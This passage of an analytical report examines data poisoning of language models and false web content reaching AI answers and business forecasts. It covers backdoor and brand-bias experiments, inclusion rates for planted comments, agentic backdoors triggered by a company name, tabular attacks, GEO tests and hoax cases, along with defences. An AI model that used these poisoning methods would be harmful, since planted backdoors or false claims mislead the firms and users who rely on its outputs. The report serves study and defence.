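The study made models produce gibberish, which is easy to notice, in response to a trigger phrase that nobody types by accident. It didn't test whether 250 web pages can make an AI system favour a company or bias a business forecast. A forecast about a real company draws on plenty of genuine text, which can contradict a planted claim. The researchers tested the main models straight after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, but not after the tuning that turns a model into a usable assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

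In its account of the study, Anthropic calls the planted behaviours "low-stakes" and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. It adds that the attacker's main difficulty has always been getting documents into the training data at all, rather than the number needed.

### How many planted comments get through

Public comments are one way in. As mentioned earlier, 3.4% of the pages sampled for *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* had comments. The researchers posted nothing on live sites. They took saved pages, replaced real comments with planted ones of about 38 words, and ran the pages through the same kind of software that prepares Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters:

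0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

A random page in the crawl has an estimated 0.13% chance of accepting a planted comment and carrying it into the finished training set. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. To get 250 comments in, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting.

The estimate may be too high because it counts every page with comments as open to the attacker. In another sample, only 23% of such pages had a form that accepted comments without an account, and moderators and spam filters would remove some of the posts. The estimate could also be too low, because more than half of the remaining pages failed the language checks, and an attacker who chose English-language sites would lose far fewer. Reworking the comments to suit the filters did not clearly help, presumably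 because the filters' results depend mostly on the surrounding page.

### What the comments did to trained models

The researchers also trained models on text that praised one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. To test a model, they took a sentence that favoured the company the attacker was promoting, swapped the two names, and checked which version the model gave a higher probability. Models trained without planted text gave the version favouring that company a higher probability in 51% to 57% of cases.

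The table shows the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points. The amounts of planted text are based on the roughly 40 training tokens per parameter that the researchers used.

| Model size (parameters) | Planted share | Planted tokens | Rise before tuning | Rise after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
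| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share of the training data here too. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points, and 284,000 moved a model eleven times its size by 11.1 points, although their share was ten times lower. But 260,000 tokens is roughly 5,000 comments of this length, not 250. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to target about four million pages to get that many comments included.

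Tuning on clean data removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The researchers used only 20 test items for each pair of companies, so a rise of two or three points could easily be chance. The planted text that produced these figures also looked like a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could filter out. When the researchers removed the conversation labels, the 1.3-billion-parameter model showed no effect after tuning. These results therefore provide little evidence that comments can make a finished assistant prefer a brand, though all the models are tiny by current standards.

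The researchers propose three changes for developers but tested none of them:

- Extraction software could recognise comments, then drop them or filter them separately from the article.
- Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.
- They could compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier.

Dropping comments would close this route most completely, but it would also remove genuine customer opinions. Lower weights would affect many harmless blogs. Comparing copies over time would flag every active discussion, so a developer would still need a way to tell planted comments from real ones.

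### What the buyer of a trained model can test

A firm that buys or rents a language model can't apply any of these fixes and can only test the model's answers. Standard accuracy tests may reveal broad damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with larger corrupted shares and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

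relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × (corrupted share)^a

Both C and a varied with the model's size and how long it had trained. Heavy, untargeted corruption therefore makes a model generally worse, which a buyer might notice.

Targeted content is much harder to detect this way. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. This experiment is closer to a business case than the gibberish one because the planted content was false claims.

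A backdoor can also survive tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted one in 0.1% of the pretraining text, then tuned the models on clean data to operate a computer as agents. The trigger was a company's name in a file path, which can come up without the attacker's help. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, carried out the planted behaviour at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the prompts with this trigger, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was an unusual string. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size).

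The backdoor grew stronger with model size, whereas the brand preferences faded more in larger models after tuning. This may be because tuning trains a model to answer ordinary questions, including product comparisons, but doesn't include the trigger, so it doesn't weaken the backdoor. Hu and colleagues also planted far more text, about 100 million tokens, which is over 200 times as many as the 250 documents contained, although some backdoors still worked with a small fraction of that amount.

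A buyer can use the name-swapping test to check whether a model prefers one company to another, by asking the same question twice with its own name and a competitor's exchanged. Different answers show that the model favours one company, but they do not show why, since genuine text also favours some companies. To test for a backdoor, the buyer would have to guess the trigger. Comparing models from two vendors is of limited help, because both vendors may have trained on the same Common Crawl pages.

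Many firms also fine-tune a bought model, meaning that they train it further on their own examples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that testing each new dataset separately before combining them can miss a problem. They fine-tuned a model on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with a bird name that went out of use long ago. The model then wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8% of its answers to Michael. When they added 20,000 examples with other users and modern bird names, the figure rose to 72%. The clean examples probably showed the model what was special about Michael. A firm that combines data from several vendors should therefore test the model trained on the full mixture.

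### Models that a firm trains itself

A firm that trains its own demand, price or sentiment model on scraped data is in a better position because it can read the data, keep every version, retrain without a suspicious source and see which forecasts change. However, its datasets are small, so a few planted records can matter more. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 100 planted examples were enough to make a fine-tuned language model treat chosen phrases as negative. Someone who could add that many reviews to a sentiment model's training data might make it treat a product name as negative.

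A single false row in a table can reverse a model's prediction. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested two models that make predictions for a new row by reading a table of labelled examples, without being trained on that table. Adding an exact copy of the new row with the wrong label reversed 53% of one model's correct predictions and 65% of the other's, across 30 datasets of at most 2,400 examples each. Three such copies reversed almost all of them. Copies with the right label had almost no effect. The attack barely changed predictions for other rows, so average accuracy would not reveal it.

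Conventional models that Alparslan trained on the same tables were not necessarily safer. The false row nearly always made a random forest, which averages many decision trees, give the wrong prediction, but it hardly affected logistic regression, a simpler method that fits one formula to all the data. The attacker needs to know the exact row in advance and be able to write to the table. A check for duplicates would catch an exact copy, though perhaps not a near copy. With the two newer models, the attacker can also delete the row after the prediction, so Alparslan recommends that firms record which rows each prediction used.

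These were yes-or-no predictions, whereas prices and sales are quantities. Standard defences for quantities look for extreme values or for points that fit the model badly. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) designed planted points that do less damage but are harder to detect. These points got past existing defences, and some defences made the model less accurate than having none, perhaps because they removed unusual but genuine data. An attacker who controls many data points, such as a seller with thousands of listings in a price dataset, can keep the change to each one small.

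Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence that also estimates the model's uncertainty about each prediction and uses it to set how far a point can stray before being rejected. Unlike most earlier methods, it doesn't require knowing what share of the data is false. It helped most when the attack was stealthy and involved many points. They assumed the attacker knew the training data and the model, which is a worst case for a firm that keeps both private.

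Time series give a defender more to work with. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, studied backdoors in models that forecast many related series at once, such as traffic at hundreds of sensors. The attacker plants a trigger pattern in some of the series and replaces the values that follow it. A model that learns to minimise squared error then obeys a simple rule:

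change in the forecast after the trigger = average planted change after the trigger in the training data

The attacker can vary the planted values, but if the changes average out to zero, the model learns nothing from them. Any effective attack therefore leaves a repeated pattern in the data. Obioma and colleagues' method distinguishes planted patterns from ordinary rush hours by looking for segments that are more alike than the same hours on different days. Before training, it replaces the suspicious values with estimates from the other series.

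The method identified 99.8% of the altered series in traffic, weather and electricity data. It cut the average effect of one leading attack from 0.644 to 0.013, on a scale where 1 means the attack always works with the trigger and never without it. It still found 351 of 352 altered series when the attacker could test each draft against the defence. The firm needs only the series it already holds, without any clean reference data.

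Obioma and colleagues did not test the method on prices or sales, and it may work less well on scraped prices. It assumes that the attacker alters a minority of the series and that the missing values can be predicted from the others. In clean traffic and electricity data, the other series typically explained 93% to 98% of the variation in each one, but a competitor's price can change for reasons that affect no other seller. A genuine promotion every Friday also leaves a repeated pattern.

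## Recorded cases of false web content in markets and AI answers

Outside the laboratory, false web content has moved share prices, settled a bet and appeared in a live AI system's answers. The best-measured cases predate today's language models because stock exchanges record every trade, while nobody keeps a public record of the web content AI systems use.

### Three hoaxes that moved prices

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the official Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) to report falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. *Hackers send fake market-moving AP tweet on White House explosions* (Selyukh, 2013) reports that virtually all US markets fell within three minutes. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, briefly fell about 14 points, or 0.9%, losing $136.5 billion in value.

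The tweet appeared at 1:07 pm and the market was almost back to normal by 1:13, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Syrian Electronic Army hacks AP; DOW briefly tumbles*. AP and the White House denied the report within minutes. The tweet stayed up for four minutes, according to the broadcaster CNBC, cited in ASIS International's *Hack of AP Twitter Account* (2013). The Syrian Electronic Army, a group supporting Syria's president, claimed responsibility. US prosecutors later charged members of the group with conspiracy, including over a terrorism hoax, according to the Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*.

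Some traders blamed automatic trading for the fall. That doesn't prove that any program read the tweet, since programs that only follow prices would also have sold once other traders did. But the false tweet did appear on Bloomberg's trading terminals, which had begun showing tweets earlier that year, and the company told Selyukh that it wasn't reconsidering the practice. Software can now trade on headlines more directly. Wang and Saxena note that customers of the broker Robinhood can let outside AI agents trade shares for them, and that two other brokers have followed.

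The second hoax used EDGAR, the government database where the US market regulator, the SEC, publishes company filings. On 14 May 2015, a firm calling itself PTG Capital filed an offer there to buy the cosmetics company Avon for $18.75 a share, when the shares cost about $6.50. Primack (2015), in *SEC enables Avon stock scam, and doesn’t seem to care*, explains that anyone with an EDGAR username and password could file a document that appeared under Avon's ticker symbol, and that the SEC verified neither.

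Avon's shares rose 20% after a filing announced a false offer to buy the company for $18.75 a share, according to the SEC (2015). If everyone had believed the offer, the price should have risen close to $18.75, nearly three times its starting level. The shares gained only about a tenth of that increase, so traders seem to have given the offer roughly a one-in-ten chance, although a temporary trading halt may also have limited the rise. Traders had good reason for doubt, because the filing twice called the buyer "TPG Capital", the name of a well-known investment firm, and the phone numbers and addresses of the buyer's lawyers were not real.

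Avon denied the offer after about an hour and a half, but the next day the filing was still the first result in an EDGAR search for Avon. An SEC spokesman told Primack that the database is "a repository for what is filed, not what is accurate." Under the SEC's rules, only the person who filed a document could ask for its removal.

The SEC traced the filing to Bulgaria and alleged that a trader there made about $5,000 by selling part of his position during the rise. It also accused the same group of faking an EDGAR filing about a chocolate company in 2012 and a press release about an insurer in 2014. A court froze two accounts holding about $2 million. The case ended in 2020 with two settlements and a default judgment against the trader, and the SEC dropped its claims against two supposed buyers because they had never existed.

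The third hoax was a press release announcing that Walmart would accept the cryptocurrency Litecoin. The distribution service GlobeNewswire published it at 9:30 am on 13 September 2021. Crawley (2021) reports that Litecoin's price rose 29%, from $175.45 to $225.75, and then fell back to $178. Case and Hajric (2021) put the rise at 33%. Walmart denied the news within an hour. GlobeNewswire removed the release at about 11:15 and, according to Walmart (2021), told its readers to disregard it.

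Anyone who looked for a second source that morning would have found several, all repeating the same release. *Walmart has not partnered with Litecoin, despite reports* (The Block, 2021) notes that the Litecoin Foundation shared the release on Twitter before deleting its post, and that multiple news organisations reported the story as true. The release stayed online for at least 45 minutes after Walmart's denial, so a crawler that arrived in that time could have saved the false story without the correction.

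These hoaxes came through channels that a careful firm might well trust: a leading news agency, a regulator's database and an established press-release service. Each made a dramatic claim about a famous organisation, which quickly denied it. A false report about a small supplier might go uncorrected for much longer.

### Paid articles about small companies

The best evidence on less famous companies comes from a stock-promotion scandal. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023) examines articles that the SEC had investigated as paid promotion disguised as independent analysis. The articles appeared on websites such as Seeking Alpha, where members of the public publish investment research. An earlier version of the paper, *Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019), describes the sample in more detail. A whistleblower who had gone undercover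 helped identify 171 fraudulent articles by 20 authors about 47 companies.

The researchers compared the fraudulent articles with genuine ones published on the same platform at the same time. In the three days after publication, abnormal trading volume rose over 50% more for the fraudulent articles. Company-specific price volatility was about 40% higher. Among the smallest tenth of companies, share prices rose by an average of 8% over six months, lost the whole gain within a year, and ended 2.5% below where they started. The researchers found no price effect for large companies.

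The articles may not have caused all of the 8%. Small companies were more likely to issue press releases and regulatory filings around the time of the fraudulent articles, which suggests a coordinated campaign. This is less of a problem for the three-day results because they cover a shorter period, though a press release on the same day could affect them too.

Other researchers dispute the effect on prices. Advisor Perspectives' *Does Fake News Move the Stock Market* (2018) describes a study in which prices reacted no differently to fake articles than to matched genuine ones, over both short and long periods. The companies in that study were tiny, worth $41.3 million on average. Researchers agree more that fake articles attract readers. *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, which also used the SEC's case, found that fake articles drew significantly more attention than legitimate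 ones. Commenters showed no sign of being able to detect the fraud, and Seeking Alpha's editors had only a modest ability to do so.

After the SEC announced its investigation of the fraud, people traded less in response to all articles on these platforms, including honest ones. For small firms, trading volume fell by 23.5%. Kogan and colleagues found no similar fall after articles in the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*. A firm that discovers it has relied on planted content could make the same mistake by discarding a whole category of sources, including the only good information about some small companies.

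The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) reports on a study of 125,475 financial articles written by members of the public. Fake articles appeared more often in the days before a company's quarterly results, when uncertainty and attention are highest, and lost their influence once the real figures came out. For a firm that tracks competitors, the week before results is therefore the riskiest time to rely on such articles, and also the time when a forecast is most useful.

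This research measured the reactions of human investors and whatever trading software they used, and none of it tested AI systems. An AI system that collected Seeking Alpha articles would have collected the fraudulent ones too, but nobody has shown what any system did with them.

### A map that settled a bet

In November 2025, somebody falsified an online map that the prediction market Polymarket used to settle bets automatically. The map came from the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. Polymarket users had wagered $1.3 million on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, according to investingLive's *Event markets are begging to be gamed* (2025).

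404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the Institute for the Study of War's map of Ukraine briefly showed a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket settled a bet based on the map, and the advance was then removed. The institute's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology*, published on 17 November 2025, confirms an "unauthorized and unapproved edit", which staff removed before the next day's work began. The statement doesn't mention betting or identify who made the edit. Responsible Statecraft attributes the edit to an apparent intervention by a staff member, and investingLive adds that the institute later removed a researcher from its staff page. These details suggest that an insider made the edit to influence the bet, but they don't prove it.

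The accounts also differ on when the edit was made. 404 Media puts it just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, while the institute places it on the following night in US Eastern time. A firm that had saved dated copies of the map could have checked when it changed.

The case matters for forecasting because this manipulation, unlike most, didn't have to persuade anyone. Under the rules of the bet, the map determined the outcome, so changing the map was enough. Many business contracts and automated systems work similarly, for example when a price adjusts to a published index. A false settlement can also leave a wrong answer in the historical record. Several of the experiments described earlier took their questions and outcomes from Polymarket, and a developer who tests a forecasting system on a falsely settled question will mark a correct forecast as wrong.

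The incentive is large. By mid-November 2025, Polymarket had nearly 100 open bets on the war in Ukraine, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025). The institute now adds a note to the map while staff are editing it and replaces the note when the day's changes are final. This helps only users who read the note, and a crawler that saves the map's data without it will still record provisional changes as final.

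### False claims in live AI answers

Cases involving AI answers are more recent and have fewer measurements. In a June 2026 test, researchers at the security company Lasso Security used ordinary GEO techniques on a normal-looking website to get an invented medical claim into AI answers. CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that they succeeded up to 98% of the time, without hidden instructions. That figure is the best result, not the average, and Lasso has a commercial interest in the risk. Still, the test shows that the weakness found in the laboratory experiments also exists in AI systems that people use.

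In China, a consumer-rights broadcast revealed that AI systems had recommended the Apollo-9, a product that does not exist. A man in the GEO business told the programme's reporter that merchants also used GEO tools to plant negative content about their rivals. His account is unusually direct evidence of a commercial motive to damage competitors, but it comes from one seller and doesn't identify a rival that lost sales. Other GEO businesses place hundreds of articles a day for a few dozen yuan (several dollars) each.

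The next day, someone repeated the trick with a different invented product, and it worked again. AI systems now correctly describe the Apollo-9 as fake, most likely because the broadcast led many websites to say so. This kind of correction, like Gemini's recognition of the 2013 AP tweet, does not help with a falsehood that nobody has exposed.

Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports Professor I Lo-fen's advice that investors ask several AI tools the same question, demand sources, and treat an AI summary of a company's finances only as a starting point. Demanding sources is more reliable than asking several tools, because the tools may all draw on the same planted page.

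Activists in the Reddit data-poisoning group mentioned earlier also deceived a live system, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo, by spreading a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. AdNews reports that, for some time, the summary repeated this to users who asked whether the president was dead. One of the plainly absurd posts said that the vice president was 205 years old and had infected the president with a bite.

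Luo and colleagues found that accurate pages usually outweigh planted praise, yet the false posts worked even though they were about one of the most widely covered people in the world. A likely reason is that almost nobody publishes an article to report that the president is still alive, so the false posts may have been the closest matches for that exact question. Businesses ask many similar questions. News sites report when a factory closes or a product is withdrawn, but hardly ever report that a factory is still open, so few pages may directly contradict an invented closure.

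Reddit took no action against the group because it considers the content obvious satire. A human reader would agree, but an AI summary can drop the absurd details and keep the claim. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a broader movement that hopes to make future models less useful by corrupting their training data. The DuckDuckGo case doesn't show that this works, because the false answer probably came from posts the system had just retrieved.

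People with something to sell have targeted Reddit too. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* publicised the research by Zhang and colleagues in June 2026. Moderators of forums about medical supplements then said that people were already posting content meant to influence AI answers, and some forums changed their moderation rules. These reports show that people are trying to influence AI answers, but not that any AI system repeated the posts. Moderators may also sometimes misjudge the posters' intentions, since ordinary spam looks much the same.

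Platforms have responded by tightening their spam controls. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day, have caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments, and have cut users' exposure to spam by 20%. These figures cover all spam, so they don't show how many planted posts remain. Google extended its spam rules in June 2026 to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, according to *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge*, by the marketing agency Truelogic. The rule alone is little evidence of how well Google enforces it.

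### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

The largest documented efforts are political. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days. Of its roughly 100 reports, 73 appeared within two days and none had a named author. A researcher quoted in the article said an advertising firm built the site and received nearly a million dollars through subcontracts from the Israeli government. *The Guardian* described the aim as preparing chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments.

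People disagree about how much such campaigns achieve. According to the column, published falsehoods eventually enter a model's training data, where their sources are lost and nobody can check them. The training experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt this effect, because filtering and tuning removed much of the planted content or its influence. False content can reach AI answers faster through retrieval, but a hundred reports on one new website still have to compete with established sources.

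The campaign's output and spending cannot settle this disagreement because they measure only effort. To test its effect properly, researchers would ask chatbots the same questions before and after the campaign, check which answers cited the site, and compare the results with answers on subjects the campaign ignored. Without that comparison, they could not rule out that a chatbot repeating a propagandist's argument had drawn it from another source, such as a newspaper.

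For companies too, the risk is probably greatest on obscure subjects. Half a million words about a minor trade rule or a mid-sized supplier could easily exceed everything else written about it on the web.

### False prices shown to scrapers

A website can often recognise an automated visitor, for example by its network address or the speed of its requests, and show it a page that no customer sees. Some site owners send corrupted material to AI crawlers this way, as the Poison Fountain project encourages them to do. Retailers could use the same method to mislead competitors, and the pricing model described earlier suggests that showing a falsely high price would be the most profitable way to do so.

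There is very little public evidence of price-monitoring firms being fed false prices. No well-documented case appears to identify the retailer that showed false prices to a competitor's crawler, the firm that collected them, and a pricing decision that followed. Poison Fountain isn't such a case, because its material contains no prices.

It would be difficult to prove that a shop had misled a firm by showing its crawler a false price. An investigator would need two copies of the same page from the same moment, one as a customer saw it and one as the crawler saw it. Different prices alone would not be enough, because many shops vary their prices by location, membership or device, or test several at once. The investigator would also have to show that the firm had used the false price.

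Some retailers may show false prices to crawlers without anyone reporting it. The retailer has no reason to admit it, the data vendor doesn't want to reveal that it sold false prices, and the victim may notice only that a competitor seems slightly expensive. But the practice may also be uncommon, because a retailer can simply block crawlers and because false prices carry risks. A retailer that mistakes a customer for a crawler shows that customer the wrong price, and a false high price on a comparison site would drive buyers away. The available evidence doesn't show whether the practice is rare or mostly unreported.

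### Harm to firms, and the cases nobody counts

The cases differ in whether an AI system took in the false content and whether anybody measured the result.

| Case | Did an AI system use the false content? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| AP tweet, 2013 | Not shown, though traders suspected automatic trading | S&P 500 down 0.9% for a few minutes |
| Avon filing, 2015 | Not shown | Shares up 20%, about $5,000 in alleged profit |
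| Walmart release, 2021 | Not shown | Litecoin up about 30%, then back |
| Paid investment articles | Not shown | More trading in small companies, disputed effect on prices |
| Myrnohrad map, 2025 | Not shown | A $1.3 million bet settled on a false advance |
| Lasso test, 2026 | Yes | Up to 98% of answers repeated the claim |
| Apollo-9 | Yes | Recommendations of a product that didn't exist |
| Rabies story, 2026 | Yes | False answers for a limited time |
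| Posts on supplement forums, 2026 | Not shown | New moderation rules |
| Fake think tank, 2026 | Not shown | None |
| False prices for crawlers | No documented case | None |

No case with a "yes" in the second column also has a measured loss to a firm. The market cases show that false content in a trusted channel can cost money within minutes, and the AI cases show that live systems repeat planted claims. A firm whose AI system reads the same channels could suffer both problems, but that is an inference from two separate kinds of evidence.

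The list is also a poor guide to how common manipulation is, because a case becomes public only if someone notices it and has a reason to speak. AP, Avon and Walmart each recognised a false statement about themselves at once. A firm that receives a slightly wrong market estimate has no obvious sign of the error, and may prefer to keep quiet if it finds it. Even large deceptions can go unnoticed for years. Zhang and colleagues mention one editor whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia went undetected for more than a decade.

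Kogan and colleagues tried to estimate how many fraudulent articles the authorities had missed. They used software that checks writing style for signs of deception and tested it on the 171 known fraudulent articles. They then applied it to about 351,000 articles from Seeking Alpha and a similar site, Motley Fool. It flagged 2.8%. If that share applies to the whole collection, that is about 9,800 articles, or 57 times the number in the SEC's case.

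This estimate could be far too high or too low. The software could not confidently classify most articles, so it probably missed many fakes. But the researchers also report an error rate of up to 10% on genuine articles by the authors they studied, and when most articles are genuine, even a small error rate wrongly flags thousands of them.

Publicity can also exaggerate the problem. Security companies sell protection against manipulation and GEO agencies sell influence over AI answers, so both benefit when manipulation looks powerful. Journalists would rather cover a false story about a president with rabies than a competitor's price that is wrong by 3%. The known cases therefore overrepresent spectacular falsehoods relative to the small, plausible errors that would do the most harm to a pricing or forecasting system.

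## What firms report in surveys and what official guidance asks of them

Surveys can capture incidents that firms do not make public. In *The state of information security report 2025*, Muncaster (2025) reports that 26% of the information security staff surveyed said their firm had experienced AI data poisoning in the previous 12 months. That would make poisoning more common than ransomware, which 19% reported.

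### How many firms say it has happened to them

The polling company Censuswide surveyed 3,001 people, two-thirds of them in the UK and the rest in the US, for ISMS.online, which sells software for meeting security standards. The survey asked a broad question, "What types of cybersecurity/information security incidents has your business experienced", and listed poisoning as a possible answer. Muncaster takes reports of poisoning to mean sabotage of AI systems that firms had built themselves, but someone whose chatbot had quoted an out-of-date price list could have given the same answer. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) went further and described a quarter of respondents' organisations as "victimized by data poisoning".

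In the same survey, about 71% of respondents said their firm had been fined for a data breach or data protection violation within the year. This is a reason for caution about the survey's results, because if that rate were typical, regulators would be fining most firms every year.

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) uses a representative sample of British businesses. It found that 38% had experienced phishing (fraudulent messages) and 1% ransomware, down from 3% a year earlier. Muncaster's figures are 30% and 19%. The government sample consists mostly of very small businesses, while firms with security staff tend to be larger and more attractive to ransomware gangs. Size can't explain the whole difference, though, because larger firms should also have reported more phishing, and they reported less.

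Later surveys report lower or vaguer numbers. In a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,000 senior leaders, 21% had encountered manipulation of their own AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *BCG Survey Flags Attacks on AI Systems as Defensive Programs Remain Limited* (2026). That figure combines prompt injection with poisoning, so the share for false data alone could be anything up to 21%.

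IBM (2026) studied 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach and reports that more than 20% had suffered a breach of their AI models or applications. The year before, the figure was 13%, with another 8% unsure, according to Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline*. Because the study included only organisations with a data breach, the 20% does not apply to firms in general. The most common causes were compromised software connections and badly configured cloud services. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls. These figures cover break-ins, so they would not include a firm that based its prices on planted content if nobody had breached its AI.

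In a survey of 3,934 leaders in 71 countries by the consultancy PwC, conducted between May and July 2026, more than half of those asked about AI-enabled attacks put data poisoning among their top five threats (Markovic, 2026, *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*). PwC asked what leaders worried about, not what they had experienced. Markovic defines poisoning as misleading records in the data a model learns from, which excludes a false news report that a forecasting system retrieves.

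### Why the same answer fits very different realities

A firm that answers such a question can make two mistakes. It can miss a real attack, or it can blame an attacker for an accident:

reported share = attacked share × share of those who notice + (1 − attacked share) × share who wrongly suspect an attack

The survey's 26% can't show whether poisoning is rare or widespread, because no survey has measured how many firms are attacked, how many of those notice, or how many others mistake a data error for an attack. In an invented example, if 52% of firms were attacked, half of them noticed, and nobody raised a false alarm, the survey would report 26%. It would also report 26% if only 5% were attacked, half of them noticed, and a quarter of the other firms mistook a data error for an attack, but nine in ten of those reports would then be wrong.

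Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, quoted in CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026), thinks most firms could notice the problems that poisoning causes but not where they came from. He compares this to a house where one leaking pipe has caused damp in several rooms. Many firms are also unsure about attacks that are easier to spot. Alsop's *A third of European organisations don't know if they've been hit* (2026) reports that 35% of European organisations polled by the professional association ISACA couldn't say whether they had suffered an AI-powered cyberattack.

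The survey sponsors ISMS.online, IBM, PwC and BCG have reasons to prefer the alarming reading, because they all sell products or advice that a worried firm might buy. Muncaster concludes that firms unsure whether they had suffered an incident involving unapproved AI tools "probably did". DSIT, which has nothing to sell, also warns that its figures may be too low, because they include only attacks that firms identified and were willing to report.

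Despite the amount of poisoning they reported, about 86% of the same respondents said their organisation was prepared to detect, defend against and recover from it, but nobody tested whether this was true. The experiments on forecasting and research agents suggest that many would do worse than they expect, at least when the planted content is well made.

### How far firms rely on outside data, and how they vet it

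Investment firms depend heavily on alternative data, meaning information from outside company filings, press releases and analysts' reports. It includes card transactions, satellite images and scraped web content. *AI's Integration Into Alternative Data Fuels New Opportunities and Challenges* (2026), a survey by Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises investment funds, found that 90% of respondents used such data, up from 67% a year earlier. All of them used AI at least moderately for investment research, managing portfolios or trading. The sample was only 107 people at private equity, hedge and venture capital funds, so part of the increase may reflect who happened to answer.

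Investment firms' use of alternative data is probably growing. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *AI Fuels Buy-Side Spending Boom on Alternative Data* found that about 60% of them had increased their use over two years. Firms were showing more interest in web-scraped and crowd-sourced data, which are among the easiest kinds for outsiders to influence.

Companies that build AI systems rely on the live web even more. In February 2026, the research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 500 practitioners at such companies for Bright Data's *Data for AI 2026* (2026). Of these, 97% said their AI needed real-time web access, and the most common use was market research and similar business analysis, at 76%. Bright Data sells web data, and a survey of companies that build AI is weak evidence about ordinary retailers. Still, 56% said greater trust in the AI's output was a reason to connect it to the live web. Fresh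 data corrects a model's outdated knowledge, but it also gives strangers a way to feed the model false information.

There is less evidence on vetting. Respondents to Lowenstein Sandler's survey named the time needed to vet data vendors as a leading concern, and 40% worried about the time and cost of vetting the quality and reliability of AI systems they bought. Nearly nine in ten had a formal policy on using AI in investment and trading. Scott Moss, who co-wrote the study, told Private Equity Law Report that AI increases the need for clear provenance (*Alternative Data and AI Becoming Integral to Investment Processes, Survey Finds*, 2026). A firm may have a policy that requires clear provenance and still not compare purchased figures with the pages they came from.

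DSIT found that 15% of British businesses, and 48% of large ones, reviewed the cyber security risks posed by their immediate suppliers. But a data vendor can pass that review and still deliver false prices. It would be more useful to ask firms how many scraped prices they had compared with what a customer saw the same day.

Markovic also reports PwC's advice that when an outcome must be right every time, an AI agent's work should pass through a control that the agent can't influence. For web data, that control also needs information from a source other than the page the agent read.

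### Careless data or hostile data

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, argues in *Poisoned truth* that firms' main problem is bad data hygiene, which he calls pollution, as opposed to poisoning. Firms connect a language model to personnel systems, old shared folders, email archives, outdated manuals and early drafts, and then expect reliable answers. The copies conflict, and nobody has decided which one is right. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning says the only difference between pollution and poisoning is intent.

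Lee has a strong case. Almost every large firm has stale documents, which can make answers wrong without anyone intending it. Few attacks on companies have been confirmed, and Lee says most known examples are demonstrations. Patrick Fussell, who leads simulated attacks at IBM, likewise finds more support for the concern in academic studies than in public incident response. A firm that doesn't know which of its conflicting records is correct also can't tell when somebody has altered one, so it needs to tidy its data first, even if attackers are its main worry.

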